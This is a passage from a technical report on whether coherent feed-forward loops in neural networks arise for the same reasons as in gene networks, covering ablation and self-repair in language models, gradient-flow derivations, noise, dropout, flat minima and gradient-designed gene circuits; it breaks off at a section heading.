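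The AND gates usually joined components with different functions, while the OR gates joined components that had the same function and could replace one another. The additive connections tended to combine an early component with a later one, and they contributed most to the output. Of the three types, they look most like the direct and indirect paths of a feed-forward loop, at least where the early component also acts on the later one. If they are such paths, the loops in GPT-2 may mostly add their inputs.

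The study doesn't establish how common AND gates are, because one search method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones. An AND gate also doesn't necessarily filter noise. A component that requires information about both who is in the story and whose name has appeared twice would need an AND gate even if the input contained no noise.

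### What happens when researchers remove a component

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than expected because later components compensate. Garg and Beck cite several earlier findings of this kind. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensate when one is missing, and Lad and colleagues (2024) found that deleting or swapping middle layers left 72 to 95 per cent of predictions unchanged.

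These results show redundancy, but we would not expect compensation from a coherent loop. Removing A from a coherent loop does more damage than losing the direct path alone, because it also weakens the support that C receives through B. If a later component compensates instead, A's effect through that component must oppose A's direct effect, as in an incoherent loop.

For example, suppose A adds 10 to the score of the right answer and also activates B, which subtracts 3. Removing A also stops B from subtracting, so the score falls by only 7. This smaller drop can be mistaken for the model repairing some of the damage.

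Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair usually is. They treat removal as one point on a scale, λ, which gives the strength and sign of a signal, and propose that the response of a downstream unit r follows

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part of the response that does not depend on the signal, and γ_r is how strongly the unit responds to it. On a task about judging factual claims, 68 of 81 downstream directions in four language models followed this straight-line rule.

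A noise filter should respond very little to a weak signal and much more once the signal passes a threshold. Most of the directions in this study follow the straight-line rule, responding in proportion to the signal throughout, so they do not look like threshold filters. However, the result covers only one task, and a straight-line response for each direction doesn't rule out an AND gate between two different signals.

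*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and tracked how later heads compensated. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, backup heads contributed more to the answer. Copy-suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word it is about to copy, weakened and had almost stopped suppressing by the tenth removal. Both changes helped the answer, so the retrieval heads' effects through these later heads had been opposing their direct effect.

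But the circuit is more complicated than a three-part loop. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected later heads produced almost no increase in the backup heads. The signal that normally suppresses the backup heads must therefore reach them at least partly by other routes.

Some compensation may not need a learned circuit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), also cited by Garg and Beck, traced part of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the running total before it enters a layer. If removing a component shrinks the total by 10 per cent, rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11 per cent.

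Backup components also complicate the interaction test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that components that seem unimportant in the intact model can become important once the main circuit is removed. Suppose C is nearly an AND gate, but switching off either path activates a backup that raises C from 0.1 to 0.5. The interaction becomes 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so C appears to add its two inputs. The test must therefore hold the rest of the model fixed while each path is off.

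### How the model responds to small disturbances

A filter should make C insensitive to small disturbances but not to large ones. Garg and Beck tested disturbances of different sizes by taking the difference between a model's internal states on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then adding a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it to the clean state. For each size, they compared the change in an output score with a straight-line prediction based on the slope at the clean state.

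The prediction was accurate for small disturbances, whether or not the model later recovered from the full corruption. Under the full corruption, the prediction error was about eight times as large on prompts where the model failed as on prompts where it succeeded.

A filter with a threshold could produce this pattern, but a smooth curve would produce much the same one. If the score stayed constant up to some point and then fell sharply, the straight-line prediction would work at first and then fail. If the departure from the line instead grew smoothly with the square of the disturbance, it would be 16 times as large at full strength as at quarter strength.

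An accurate prediction doesn't show that the model filtered out the disturbance either. A straight line would fit the score whether it stayed flat, as it would behind a filter, or fell in proportion to the disturbance. The slope at the clean state would distinguish the two cases, since a filter's slope should be close to zero. Researchers would still need to switch off the two paths of a particular loop to find out whether that loop did the filtering.

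## Why might gradient descent build agreeing paths without any noise?

Gradient descent can make the two paths of a loop agree because both paths can reduce the same error. If C's output is too low, strengthening either the direct or the indirect path raises it. Training therefore strengthens both until the error is gone, even if there is no noise to filter.

A loop with three weights is enough to show this. The derivation is this report's own, but it draws on published work on deep linear networks, in which every element adds up its weighted inputs.

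### A loop with three weights

Let *a* be the weight from A to C, *b* the weight from A to B, and *c* the weight from B to C. If A has the value *x*, then B is *bx* and C is (*a* + *bc*)*x*. Suppose the correct output is *kx*, and *x*² averages 1. The loss is then

L = ½(k − a − bc)².

Write *e* for the remaining error, k − a − bc. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the weights change at the rates

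da/dt = e, db/dt = ce, dc/dt = be.

By the product rule, the strength of the indirect path changes at the rate

d(bc)/dt = (b² + c²)e.

Since b² + c² is never negative, the two paths always move in the same direction. Both rise when the output is too low and fall when it is too high.

The two paths can still end up with opposite signs, because an indirect path that starts with the wrong sign may not have changed sign by the time the error reaches zero. The table shows three runs with k = 1 and *a* starting at 0.

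| Starting b and c | Indirect path at start | Final a | Final indirect path | Coherent at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.935 | 0.065 | Yes |
| 0.2 and −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.985 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | −0.01 | 1.001 | −0.001 | No |

The second and third runs differ because b² − c² never changes during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this rule for a chain of two weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, and it also holds for *b* and *c* in the loop. In the second run, b² − c² stays at 0.03, so *b* can't reach zero. When *a* is about 0.55, *c* passes through zero and the indirect path changes sign. In the third run, *b* and *c* are equally strong and shrink together, so neither crosses zero.

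Without the direct path, a network at the third starting point would never learn the task, because its two weights would shrink towards zero. In the loop, *a* can supply nearly all of the output, so the network reaches the right value even though its indirect path is slightly wrong.

### How often do the paths end up agreeing?

As *a* rises from 0, *b* + *c* grows in proportion to exp(*a*), while *b* − *c* shrinks in proportion to exp(−*a*). The indirect path is therefore

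bc = ¼[(b₀ + c₀)² exp(2a) − (b₀ − c₀)² exp(−2a)],

where b₀ and c₀ are the starting weights. Training stops when a + bc = k. The indirect path ends up positive if the first term in the brackets is already larger than the second when *a* = *k*.

Suppose b₀ and c₀ are small, independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero. The probability that the loop ends up sign-coherent is then

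(2/π) arctan[exp(2k)].

For k = 1 this is 0.914, so about 91 per cent of such loops end up coherent, although only 50 per cent of the indirect paths push the right way at the start. There is no noise in the inputs, the weights or the training.

Sign coherence alone is therefore not evidence that a loop filters noise. Even if 90 per cent of the loops in a trained network are coherent, we can't assume that only 50 per cent would have been coherent if filtering had been useless.

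The 91 per cent baseline depends on the size of the target. It is 78 per cent with k = 0.5 and 99 per cent with k = 2, because a larger target keeps the error positive for longer and gives the indirect path more time to change sign. A coherent indirect path can also contribute very little. In the first run it supplies only 6.5 per cent of the output.

### Why the shorter path usually learns first

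The direct path usually removes most of the error because its growth rate doesn't depend on any other weight. In the first run, it initially grows at rate *e*, while the indirect path grows at 0.02*e*. The weights *b* and *c* each grow slowly while the other is small, so the direct path removes most of the error before they have grown much.

The formulas for each path on its own show how large this head start is. With k = 1, a direct path starting from zero gets halfway to the target after 0.69 units of time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that a chain of two small weights learns along an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau before a rapid rise. By their formula, the chain gets halfway after 2.3 units of time if it starts from b = c = 0.1, and after 4.6 if it starts from b = c = 0.01.

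More links make the wait longer. If a path has *n* equal weights and a total strength of *p*, its strength grows at the rate

n p^(2 − 2/n) e.

At a strength of 0.01, this is *e* for one weight, 0.02*e* for two and about 0.006*e* for three. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) makes a related point about networks with skip connections, such as residual connections. The error signal that reaches an early layer is a sum over all the paths back through the network, and when signals are small, the path with the fewest steps dominates.

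#### When the longer path can win

A direct path can end up contributing less than the indirect paths if there are many of them. Suppose A reaches C directly and also through 50 separate B elements, and all the indirect weights start as Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each indirect path grows slowly, but their rates add up to about *e*, the same as the direct path's. On average, the direct path ends at about 0.47 and the indirect paths together supply the remaining 0.53.

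Since *a* now stops at 0.47 instead of near 1, each indirect path also has less time to change sign, and only about 76 per cent of the individual loops end up coherent. With 1,000 intermediates, the figure would be about 53 per cent. Nearly half of the indirect paths would then have the wrong sign, although their combined effect would still have the right one.

Sharing can speed up a longer path too. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived equations for linear networks with any feed-forward wiring and gates that can turn paths on or off for each example. The rate at which a link's weight changes is a sum over every path through that link, where each path contributes the product of its other weights and its remaining error. The three-weight loop is a simple case. A link that belongs to many paths therefore tends to change faster, so when a task has several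 solutions, the network tends to learn the one that shares the most structure.

In one of their experiments, a network had to learn to connect ten kinds of input to ten kinds of output. It could have used a separate route for each pair, but the shared route reliably dominated once training included about 40 per cent of the pairs. In the loop, a useful intermediate may likewise already be strong before C uses it. If another task has already raised *b* to 1, the indirect path to C will learn at least as fast as the direct one.

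The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, which evens out the sizes of the changes within each weight matrix. In a linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, while the spectral version learns them all at the same rate. When each weight matrix is a single number, as in the loop, the spectral version moves every weight at the same speed. From b = c = 0.1, the loop would end with a direct path of 0.56 and an indirect path of 0.44, instead of 0.935 and 0.065 under ordinary gradient descent. Small indirect paths that started with the wrong sign would almost always switch to the right one.

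### What happens when paths compete?

Paths that agree also compete, because each path removes error that the other could have removed. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied this in networks that split into parallel paths and rejoin at the output. In their equations for wide networks, every path's contribution moves in the direction that reduces the remaining error, just as in the loop, and the final contributions add up to the target.

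They trained two-path networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer on eight objects and fifteen properties. When each path had two layers of weights, the paths shared each feature roughly evenly. With three or four layers the split was less even, and with seven, each of the strongest features was concentrated in one path. Which path that was depended on the random starting weights. The researchers saw the same general trend in networks with two common nonlinear units, ReLU and tanh.

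The growth formula helps explain why depth matters. If two paths have strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, and each consists of two equal weights, the stronger path grows twice as fast, so the ratio of their strengths stays at two. With three equal weights per path, the stronger one grows about 2.5 times as fast, so the ratio increases. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found a similar effect when one of two paths received poor input early in training. The other path learned more of the feature, and the imbalance was larger in deeper networks.

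These results are a reason not to expect loops everywhere, because gradient descent can push two paths in the same direction and still leave one too weak to matter.

#### Larger steps can change the split

Gradient flow uses infinitely small steps, but real training doesn't. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that large steps can undo the winner-takes-all outcome. When the network relies on one long path, the loss rises steeply around the solution, so large steps keep overshooting it. The resulting oscillations gradually move strength to the other paths until the solution is flat enough to be stable. In tests with paths of three to seven layers, this happened even when one path was shorter and had grown faster at first.

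Their proof that an even split is flattest covers equal paths with more than two layers, and the three-weight loop behaves differently. At any solution of the loop, the sharpness, meaning the greatest curvature of the loss, is

1 + b² + c².

The sharpness is smallest when *b* and *c* are both zero, so the flattest solution uses only the direct path. The final weights of the first run have a sharpness of 1.13, so gradient descent is stable there only if the step size is below 2/1.13, or about 1.77. With the direct path alone, it would be stable for step sizes up to 2. Step sizes between these limits would therefore weaken this loop's indirect path.

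Ordinary training also estimates each slope from a random sample of examples, which adds noise. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a small residual network trained to copy its input. Many combinations of weights did this equally well. Gradient flow would stop at the first one it reached, but training with random samples and noisy labels kept drifting towards particular combinations. The split between a loop's paths may therefore keep changing after the average error has stopped falling, and noise in the connections could change it too.

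### When the paths need not agree

**Large starting weights can leave the two paths opposed.** If *b* = *c* = 2 and *k* = 1, the indirect path starts at 4, far above the target. The error pushes both paths down throughout, but the direct path goes from 0 to about −0.49 while the indirect path settles at 1.49. If *a* starts at 0 and *b* and *c* are drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, about 81 per cent of loops would end up coherent instead of 91.

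Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen found that larger networks with large starting weights learned the training task but kept much of their initial random wiring. The signs of many loops in such a network might therefore be left over from before training. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* also reports that large starting weights replace the S-shaped learning curve with an exponential one, so the shorter path wouldn't have the same head start.

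The derivation lets the direct path's weight, *a*, change, but a residual connection is a direct path whose weight is often fixed at 1. The output is then (1 + *bc*)*x*, so *bc* has to reach *k* − 1. If *k* is 1.5, *bc* moves towards 0.5 and the two paths agree, but if *k* is 0.5, *bc* moves towards −0.5 and they oppose each other. In a transformer, the residual connection is fixed, but the weights that write to it and read from it can change, so a direct path between two features is at least partly trainable.

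**Several outputs that share weights.** Suppose B also feeds a second output through a weight *d*, and the two outputs have errors e₁ and e₂. The indirect path to the first output now changes at the rate

(b² + c²)e₁ + cd e₂.

The last term can push the path the wrong way. If both errors are 1, *b* and *c* are 0.1 and *d* is −0.3, the rate is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. The first output should rise, but the indirect path to it weakens because the second output's error lowers *b*.

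**Nonlinear units.** A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes on a positive total unchanged, so a path through it exists only for some inputs. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the training equations then depend on the particular inputs and no longer have a compact form. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) also suggests caution in applying linear results to nonlinear networks, because a better starting point entirely explains why skip connections help training in linear networks but not in nonlinear ones.

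Linear theory can still be useful in some nonlinear cases. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen used it to predict how a ReLU network learned XOR (one input or the other, but not both). They treated the network as four linear paths, each active on one of the four possible inputs, and their prediction closely matched how the network trained. But they had to choose by hand when each path was active. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) likewise studies ReLU networks by calculating how linear modules train.

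Gradient descent can solve some tasks exactly only by building an incoherent loop, even without noise. Suppose C should rise as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and fall at the same rate after that. If B is a ReLU unit, C's slope is *a* where B is off and *a* + *bc* where B is on. The slope has to change sign, so the two paths must oppose each other. For example, *a* can be 1 and *bc* can be −2, with B switching on at *x* = 1.

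### Why the derivation gives no AND gate

C adds its two inputs in this loop, so the interaction between the paths is zero whatever the weights. Training can make the paths agree, but it can't make C require both inputs.

A nonlinear C could learn to wait for B, but waiting wouldn't reduce the loss in this task, because B is just a copy of A multiplied by *b* and gives C no new information. Gradient descent would favor an AND gate only if B carried information that A doesn't currently provide, such as a second input or a record of how long A has been on, and the task penalized C for responding to either path alone.

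Suppose B depends on a separate input D, A and D are each 0 or 1, and C should be 1 only when both are 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best C can do by adding its inputs and a constant is

−0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5D,

which is wrong by 0.25 every time. A ReLU unit that receives A + D − 1 gets every case right, and it is an AND gate. Gradient descent therefore has an error to reduce by moving towards one.

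Ignoring a brief pulse is this kind of task if C should respond only when A is on now and B shows that A was also on earlier.

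## Does noise push gradient descent and evolution towards the same structure?

Some kinds of noise can push both gradient descent and evolution towards paths whose effects have the same sign. The clearest case is independent noise in a network's connections while the network is running. Other kinds favor a single path or make no difference, and nobody seems to have shown that adding noise to gradient descent produces more coherent feed-forward loops.

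### Noise in the network and noise in the search

Operating noise disturbs a network while it runs. In a cell, it includes random gene expression and brief spurious signals. In a neural network, it includes corrupted inputs, fluctuating weights and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Search noise disturbs the process that changes the network. In evolution, it comes from random mutation and drift. In gradient descent, it usually comes from computing each step on a random sample of training examples.

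A filter helps a network only against operating noise, such as a spurious pulse that a bacterium can gain by ignoring. A circuit can't filter out search noise, such as the randomness of the mutations that produced the circuit, though this noise can still affect which network the search finds.

Dropout looks like search noise because engineers normally turn it off after training. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, offer a way to tell the difference, which is to shrink the step size. The effect of choosing random examples disappears as the steps become infinitely small, but the main effect of dropout remains. Suppose each unit in the last hidden layer stays on with probability p, and training scales up the surviving units to keep their average output the same. The average loss is then

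ordinary loss + (1 − p)/(2p) × S,

where S is the sum of the units' squared contributions to the output, averaged over the training examples.

Zhang and Xu tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Adding the second term to the loss, without dropout, gave about the same test accuracy as dropout (over 88 per cent). Training with neither gave 79 per cent. Gradient descent with dropout therefore minimises the error of a noisy network, so dropout counts as operating noise here.

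### When two noisy paths are better than one

An original calculation for the loop shows how operating noise can favor agreeing paths. Suppose A has the value 1, the direct path contributes u to C, and the indirect path contributes v. If u + v = 1, the average output is the same however it is split between the paths. Suppose also that independent noise with mean 1 and variance 0.5 multiplies each connection.

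The direct path has one connection, so its variance is 0.5u². The indirect path has two. The average square of each noise factor is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the average square of their product is 2.25, and the path's variance is (2.25 − 1)v². The total is

output variance = 0.5u² + 1.25v².

| Arrangement | u | v | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect path only | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
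| Best split | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| Opposing paths | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.44 |

The direct and indirect paths have independent errors, so the best split between them has 29 per cent less variance than the direct path alone, even though the indirect path is noisier. Opposing paths do badly because the direct path has to overshoot to offset the indirect one, and a stronger path carries more noise.

The best split weights each path in inverse proportion to its noise, which gives a ratio of 1/0.5 to 1/1.25, or 5 to 2. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, derive the same rule for a recurrent network that learns only how strongly to read out each direction of its activity. A biological parallel appears in Momin, Biswas and Banik (2019), *The coherent feed-forward loop acts as an efficient information transmitting motif*. In their model,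 a type 1 loop that adds its inputs has substantially less noise in C than either a two-step chain or a circuit in which A acts on B and C separately.

Expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance. Any method that minimises it will therefore benefit here from paths that agree, whether it uses gradients or mutations.

#### What gradient descent would do with this noise

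With a target of 1, about 9 per cent of noise-free loops stay incoherent because training stops before their indirect paths change sign. When the connections are noisy, the average output stays slightly below the target because a smaller output is less noisy. The remaining error keeps pushing the indirect path upwards until it is positive, so nearly every loop becomes coherent given enough training.

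The direct path settles at 0.53 and the indirect path at 0.21, for an average output of 0.74, so the indirect path supplies 29 per cent of the output. In the noise-free run that started from b = c = 0.1, it supplied only 6.5 per cent. Noise therefore affects how the output is divided between the paths much more than how often their signs agree. Someone looking for that effect in a trained network should measure path strengths as well as count signs.

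### Noise that gives no reason to build the loop

The benefit depends on each connection having its own noise. If the noise is in A, both paths carry the same error, and the output variance is 0.5(u + v)², which is 0.5 for every split. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a similar contrast in deep linear networks, where robustness to weight noise favors task-specific internal representations but robustness to input noise doesn't.

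Ordinary dropout does not favor a single loop either, because it removes units instead of connections. Losing A disables both paths, and losing B disables the indirect one. If training drops a third of the units at random, each unit's noise factor again has a variance of 0.5, but the output variance becomes

0.5 + 0.75v².

The variance is smallest when v is zero, so the direct path does best alone. An indirect path of 0.5 adds as much variance as one of −0.5, so dropout doesn't favor matching signs. The same problem arises in a transformer that applies dropout to each layer's output before adding it to the running total, because B and C then read the same damaged copy of A.

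If noise of a fixed size is added to B's output, the network can also reduce its effect by rescaling the weights. Doubling *b* and halving *c* leaves the strength of the indirect path unchanged but cuts the variance of the noise that reaches C to a quarter. Vastola and Rajan found the same effect in a recurrent network, where the best solution without a penalty on large weights has infinitely strong input weights and output weights of zero. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found a similar effect when they injected noise into the middle of a three-layer network. The weights before the noise became very large, which made the noise small relative to the signal.

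Noise can also be too strong to filter. In Vastola and Rajan's theory, if training penalises large weights, the network learns to produce no output once the noise exceeds a certain level.

### What noisy training does to a network's structure

#### Dropout spreads the work

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) proved in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* that dropout in linear networks with one hidden layer adds a penalty on each path through that layer, proportional to the square of the path's strength. When the input and output weights are tied, the best solution gives every hidden unit the same strength.

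For example, if one unit carries a total strength of 1, the sum of squares is 1, but if ten units carry 0.1 each, it is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Dropout therefore favors redundancy in the form of many parallel paths. These paths all have the same length, so they form feed-forward loops only if there is also a direct path past the hidden layer.

Dropout can also make the units' errors more independent. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) shows that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units in two-layer networks, and that the best dropout rate rises with the noise in the data. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) explains that two units trained together receive identical noise at every step, but dropout sometimes trains one without the other, so their errors are more likely to cancel.

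Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden units line up in a few shared directions. This is compatible with the finding that dropout makes units independent, because several units can respond to the same thing while making different errors, and noise averaging requires both.

#### Noisy inputs make units specialise

Bricken and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. As the noise increased, fewer units responded to each image, and the units specialised in different features.

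The units became quiet by learning negative biases, which raise the total input needed to switch them on. This is relevant to the loop because a higher threshold can turn a summing unit from an OR gate into an AND gate. But the researchers did not test whether any unit needed two particular inputs to switch on.

The noise also discouraged units with similar input weights. These units pick up the same input noise, so adding more of them doesn't average it out. Dropout has a different result because it disturbs each unit separately, which favors redundant units.

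The effect also appeared in small GPT-2 models with three blocks. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 before each MLP layer, then removed it late in training. The share of active units was 6, 2 and 13 per cent in the three layers, compared with 17, 18 and 30 per cent in a model trained without noise. The models performed about as well as before. Noise during training can therefore reduce the share of active units even after the noise is removed.

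However, sigmoid and tanh units did not become sparse. On an easier dataset, plain stochastic gradient descent could find a solution with about half the units active. AlexNet, an image network, lost about 20 percentage points of validation accuracy after noisy training.

#### Noise can favor the quietest path

Vastola and Rajan's theory also shows that early in training, when the weights are small, activity grows more slowly in noisier directions. With the network's leak rate and the target's decay rate both set to 1, and no penalty on large weights, their equations give a growth rate of 0.50 for a noise-free direction and 0.31 for one with a noise level of 1. Over ten units of training time, activity in the noise-free direction grows nearly seven times as much. Noise can therefore concentrate a network on one route before the network can average over several.

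Other experiments measured only performance. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025), networks trained with internal noise performed better under later noise than a network trained without it. We can't tell from this whether the networks trained with noise had more agreeing paths, larger weights or higher thresholds. None of the experiments on dropout or noisy inputs described here counted feed-forward loops.

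### Do current language models train with dropout?

Large language models generally don't train with dropout, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). Earlier models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10 per cent of units, but the LLaMA developers do not report using dropout. Dropout mainly prevents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data, and this is less of a danger when a model sees most of its data only once. Companies publish few training details about their newest commercial models, so some of them may use it.

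Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Dropout may still help smaller models. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* that it remained effective in overfitting language models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

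Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts in trained BERT models. One of their two editing methods worked better on models without dropout, while the other showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, though they did not locate any such copies.

Dropout is therefore an unlikely explanation for loops in most large language models. GPT-2 may be an exception, because Chen and colleagues found OR gates in it that joined interchangeable components, and dropout could have encouraged that redundancy. Training the same model with and without dropout would show whether it did.

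### When evolution behaves like gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple form of evolution follows the same slope as gradient descent. The algorithm evolves a single network by adding Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to each weight at every step. It keeps the changes if the loss falls, and keeps them with probability exp(−βΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL, so a higher β means stricter selection.

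The algorithm never calculates a slope, but it rejects more uphill changes than downhill ones. When the mutations are very small, each weight *w* moves by an average of

−(βσ²/2) × ∂L/∂*w*

per step. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random variation. For example, if β is 1, σ is 0.1 and the slope is 2, the weight falls by an average of 0.01 per step, while a typical mutation moves it by 0.1. The downhill trend takes about 100 steps to catch up with the random wandering.

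Whitelam and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations. The largest network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and its weights, averaged over 100 runs, were almost the same as those from gradient descent.

Averaging across runs can hide loops, though. A loop with *b* = *c* = 0.5 gives the same output as one with *b* = *c* = −0.5. If half the runs ended with each, the average *b* and *c* would both be zero, even though every run had an indirect path. Counting the loops in each network before averaging would avoid this problem when using the result to compare circuits.

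If L is the expected error of a network with noisy connections, gradient descent and evolution both move down the slope of L, provided that evolution meets the conditions of the proof. Both should therefore strengthen the agreeing paths in the variance calculation.

#### Where the correspondence fails

The proof requires small changes to existing weights and a loss that depends only on those weights. It excludes populations whose members influence one another and methods that change the wiring. A large mutation can cross a region of high loss that gradient descent would have to go around, or land far from any good solution. Whitelam and colleagues found that the match between evolution and gradient descent broke down as they increased mutation size.

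Their proof does not directly address recombination or gene duplication, and neither fits its conditions. Recombination swaps whole sets of connections between networks. Duplication adds a new element, which gradient descent cannot do in a network of fixed size. The proof therefore doesn't cover one of the main non-adaptive explanations for the loop in biology.

The proof also doesn't cover the two main simulations of loop evolution. Xiong and colleagues allowed gene duplication and mutations that created or destroyed links. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse used mutations that replaced a connection's value with a new random one, and offspring inherited all of a given gene's incoming connections from one parent.

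Evolution may not minimise average error either. In Estrella Dzib and Holehouse's model, a stable network entered the next generation with probability exp(−10*d*), where *d* is the fraction of genes in the wrong state. A network that always gets 10 per cent of its genes wrong has a 37 per cent chance of entering. A network that gets none wrong half the time and 20 per cent wrong the other half has the same average error but a 57 per cent chance. Gradient descent on average squared error would favour the first network, so selection can favour a less consistent network than gradient descent would, even when the noise is identical.

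### Mutational robustness and flat minima

Evolution and gradient descent may both favor networks that tolerate small changes. Biologists call a network mutationally robust if most mutations hardly affect what it does. In machine learning, a minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

Flatness and robustness to mutation are closely related mathematically. Suppose a mutation adds independent random numbers with a small variance σ² to all the weights. At a minimum, this raises the loss on average by about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A flatter minimum, meaning one where this sum is smaller, is therefore more robust to mutation.

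Noise in the search can favor flat minima even if the network itself runs without noise. In Whitelam and colleagues' algorithm, after a very long run, the probability that the network has a given set of weights is proportional to exp(−βL). A wide valley contains more low-loss settings than a narrow one, so the algorithm tends to spend more time there. With a single weight and two equally deep valleys, one four times as sharply curved as the other, it would spend about twice as long in the flatter one.

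Large steps can also create the pressure in gradient descent. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts's finding that unstable periods in training steer a network towards flatter regions. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) attributes this to a rotation of the most sharply curved directions, which turn away from their earlier orientations during an instability and turn back when training is stable.

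#### Would either one favor the loop?

For the three-weight loop, the answer depends on the kind of change. The table compares the relative damage from small random weight changes in a direct path alone and in a loop whose direct path supplies two thirds of the output, assuming that *b* and *c* are equal.

| Kind of change | Damage proportional to | Direct path only | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same typical size for every weight | 1 + b² + c² | 1 | 1.67 |
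| In proportion to each weight | a² + 2(bc)² | 1 | 0.67 |

The first row is the sharpness formula from the noise-free loop, which favors the direct path alone. The second row, for proportional changes, favors the loop. Deleting links also favors the loop, because the squared errors from deleting each link in turn add up to the same expression, a² + 2(bc)². A preference for flat minima in gradient descent corresponds to the first row, while many genetic mutations may be closer to the second, so the two kinds of robustness could favor different structures.

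Evidence from simulated gene networks is suggestive but indirect. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse found that evolving networks with noisy connections greatly increased the share of coherent loops and also made the networks more tolerant of mutations. Extra connections with the right sign can protect against both noise and mutations. But the coherent share hardly rose in populations that had mutations without noise, so mutation alone gave coherent loops little advantage in that model.

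In *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* (2019), coherent feed-forward loops were the most common three-link loop in the fittest networks, and significantly more common there than in networks with almost no fitness. This links the loops to fitness, but doesn't separate mutational robustness from the other traits that made those networks fit.

For gradient descent, the closest result is about linear networks with residual connections. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, proved that these networks reach the flattest minimum if their trainable weights start at zero. At that minimum, signal strength doesn't change drastically from one layer to the next.

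However, balance between layers does not guarantee coherence, because the trainable weights must still oppose a fixed residual connection when the output should be smaller than the input. For example, if two layers each multiply the signal by 1 + *w* and the network should halve its input, the flattest solution has *w* = −0.29 in both layers. Each path through a single layer then has the opposite sign to the path that skips both. No one has yet shown that a preference for flat minima or selection for mutational robustness produces coherent feed-forward loops.

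## On the same problem, does the search method change the circuit?

Which circuit appears seems to depend more on the task and the available parts than on whether evolution or gradient descent does the search. But when several circuits would work about equally well, the search method can affect which one appears. *Circuit Design in Biology and Machine Learning. II. Anomaly Detection* argues more generally that natural selection and machine-learning algorithms tend to modify systems in broadly similar ways. One way to test this is to give different methods the same problem and compare the circuits they find. Nobody seems to have done this for persistence detection and counted the coherent feed-forward loops, but several comparisons come close.

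### Gene circuits designed by gradient descent

Hiscock (2019), in *Adapting machine-learning algorithms to design gene circuits*, used gradient descent to design simulated gene circuits. Any gene could regulate any other, and the level yᵢ of gene *i* changed at the rate

dyᵢ/dt = φ(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ) + Iᵢ − kᵢyᵢ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, φ is a curve that levels off at high inputs, Iᵢ is any outside signal and kᵢ is the rate at which the cell removes the gene's product. The equation has no noise term. Gradient descent adjusted every W to bring the simulated output closer to the desired one.

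The circuits at this stage had too many links to interpret, so Hiscock then added a penalty proportional to the total strength of the links, deleted the links that became very weak and retrained what was left. The penalty removes redundant paths. Suppose the two paths in the three-weight loop must have a combined strength of 1. The penalty |a| + |b| + |c| is 1 for the direct path alone, at least 2 for the indirect path alone and about 1.9 if the two paths contribute equally. With a larger target, the indirect path can have the smaller penalty, but keeping both paths never gives the smallest penalty. A loop that remains after this step is therefore probably doing something that a single path can't.

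#### A stripe and a timer

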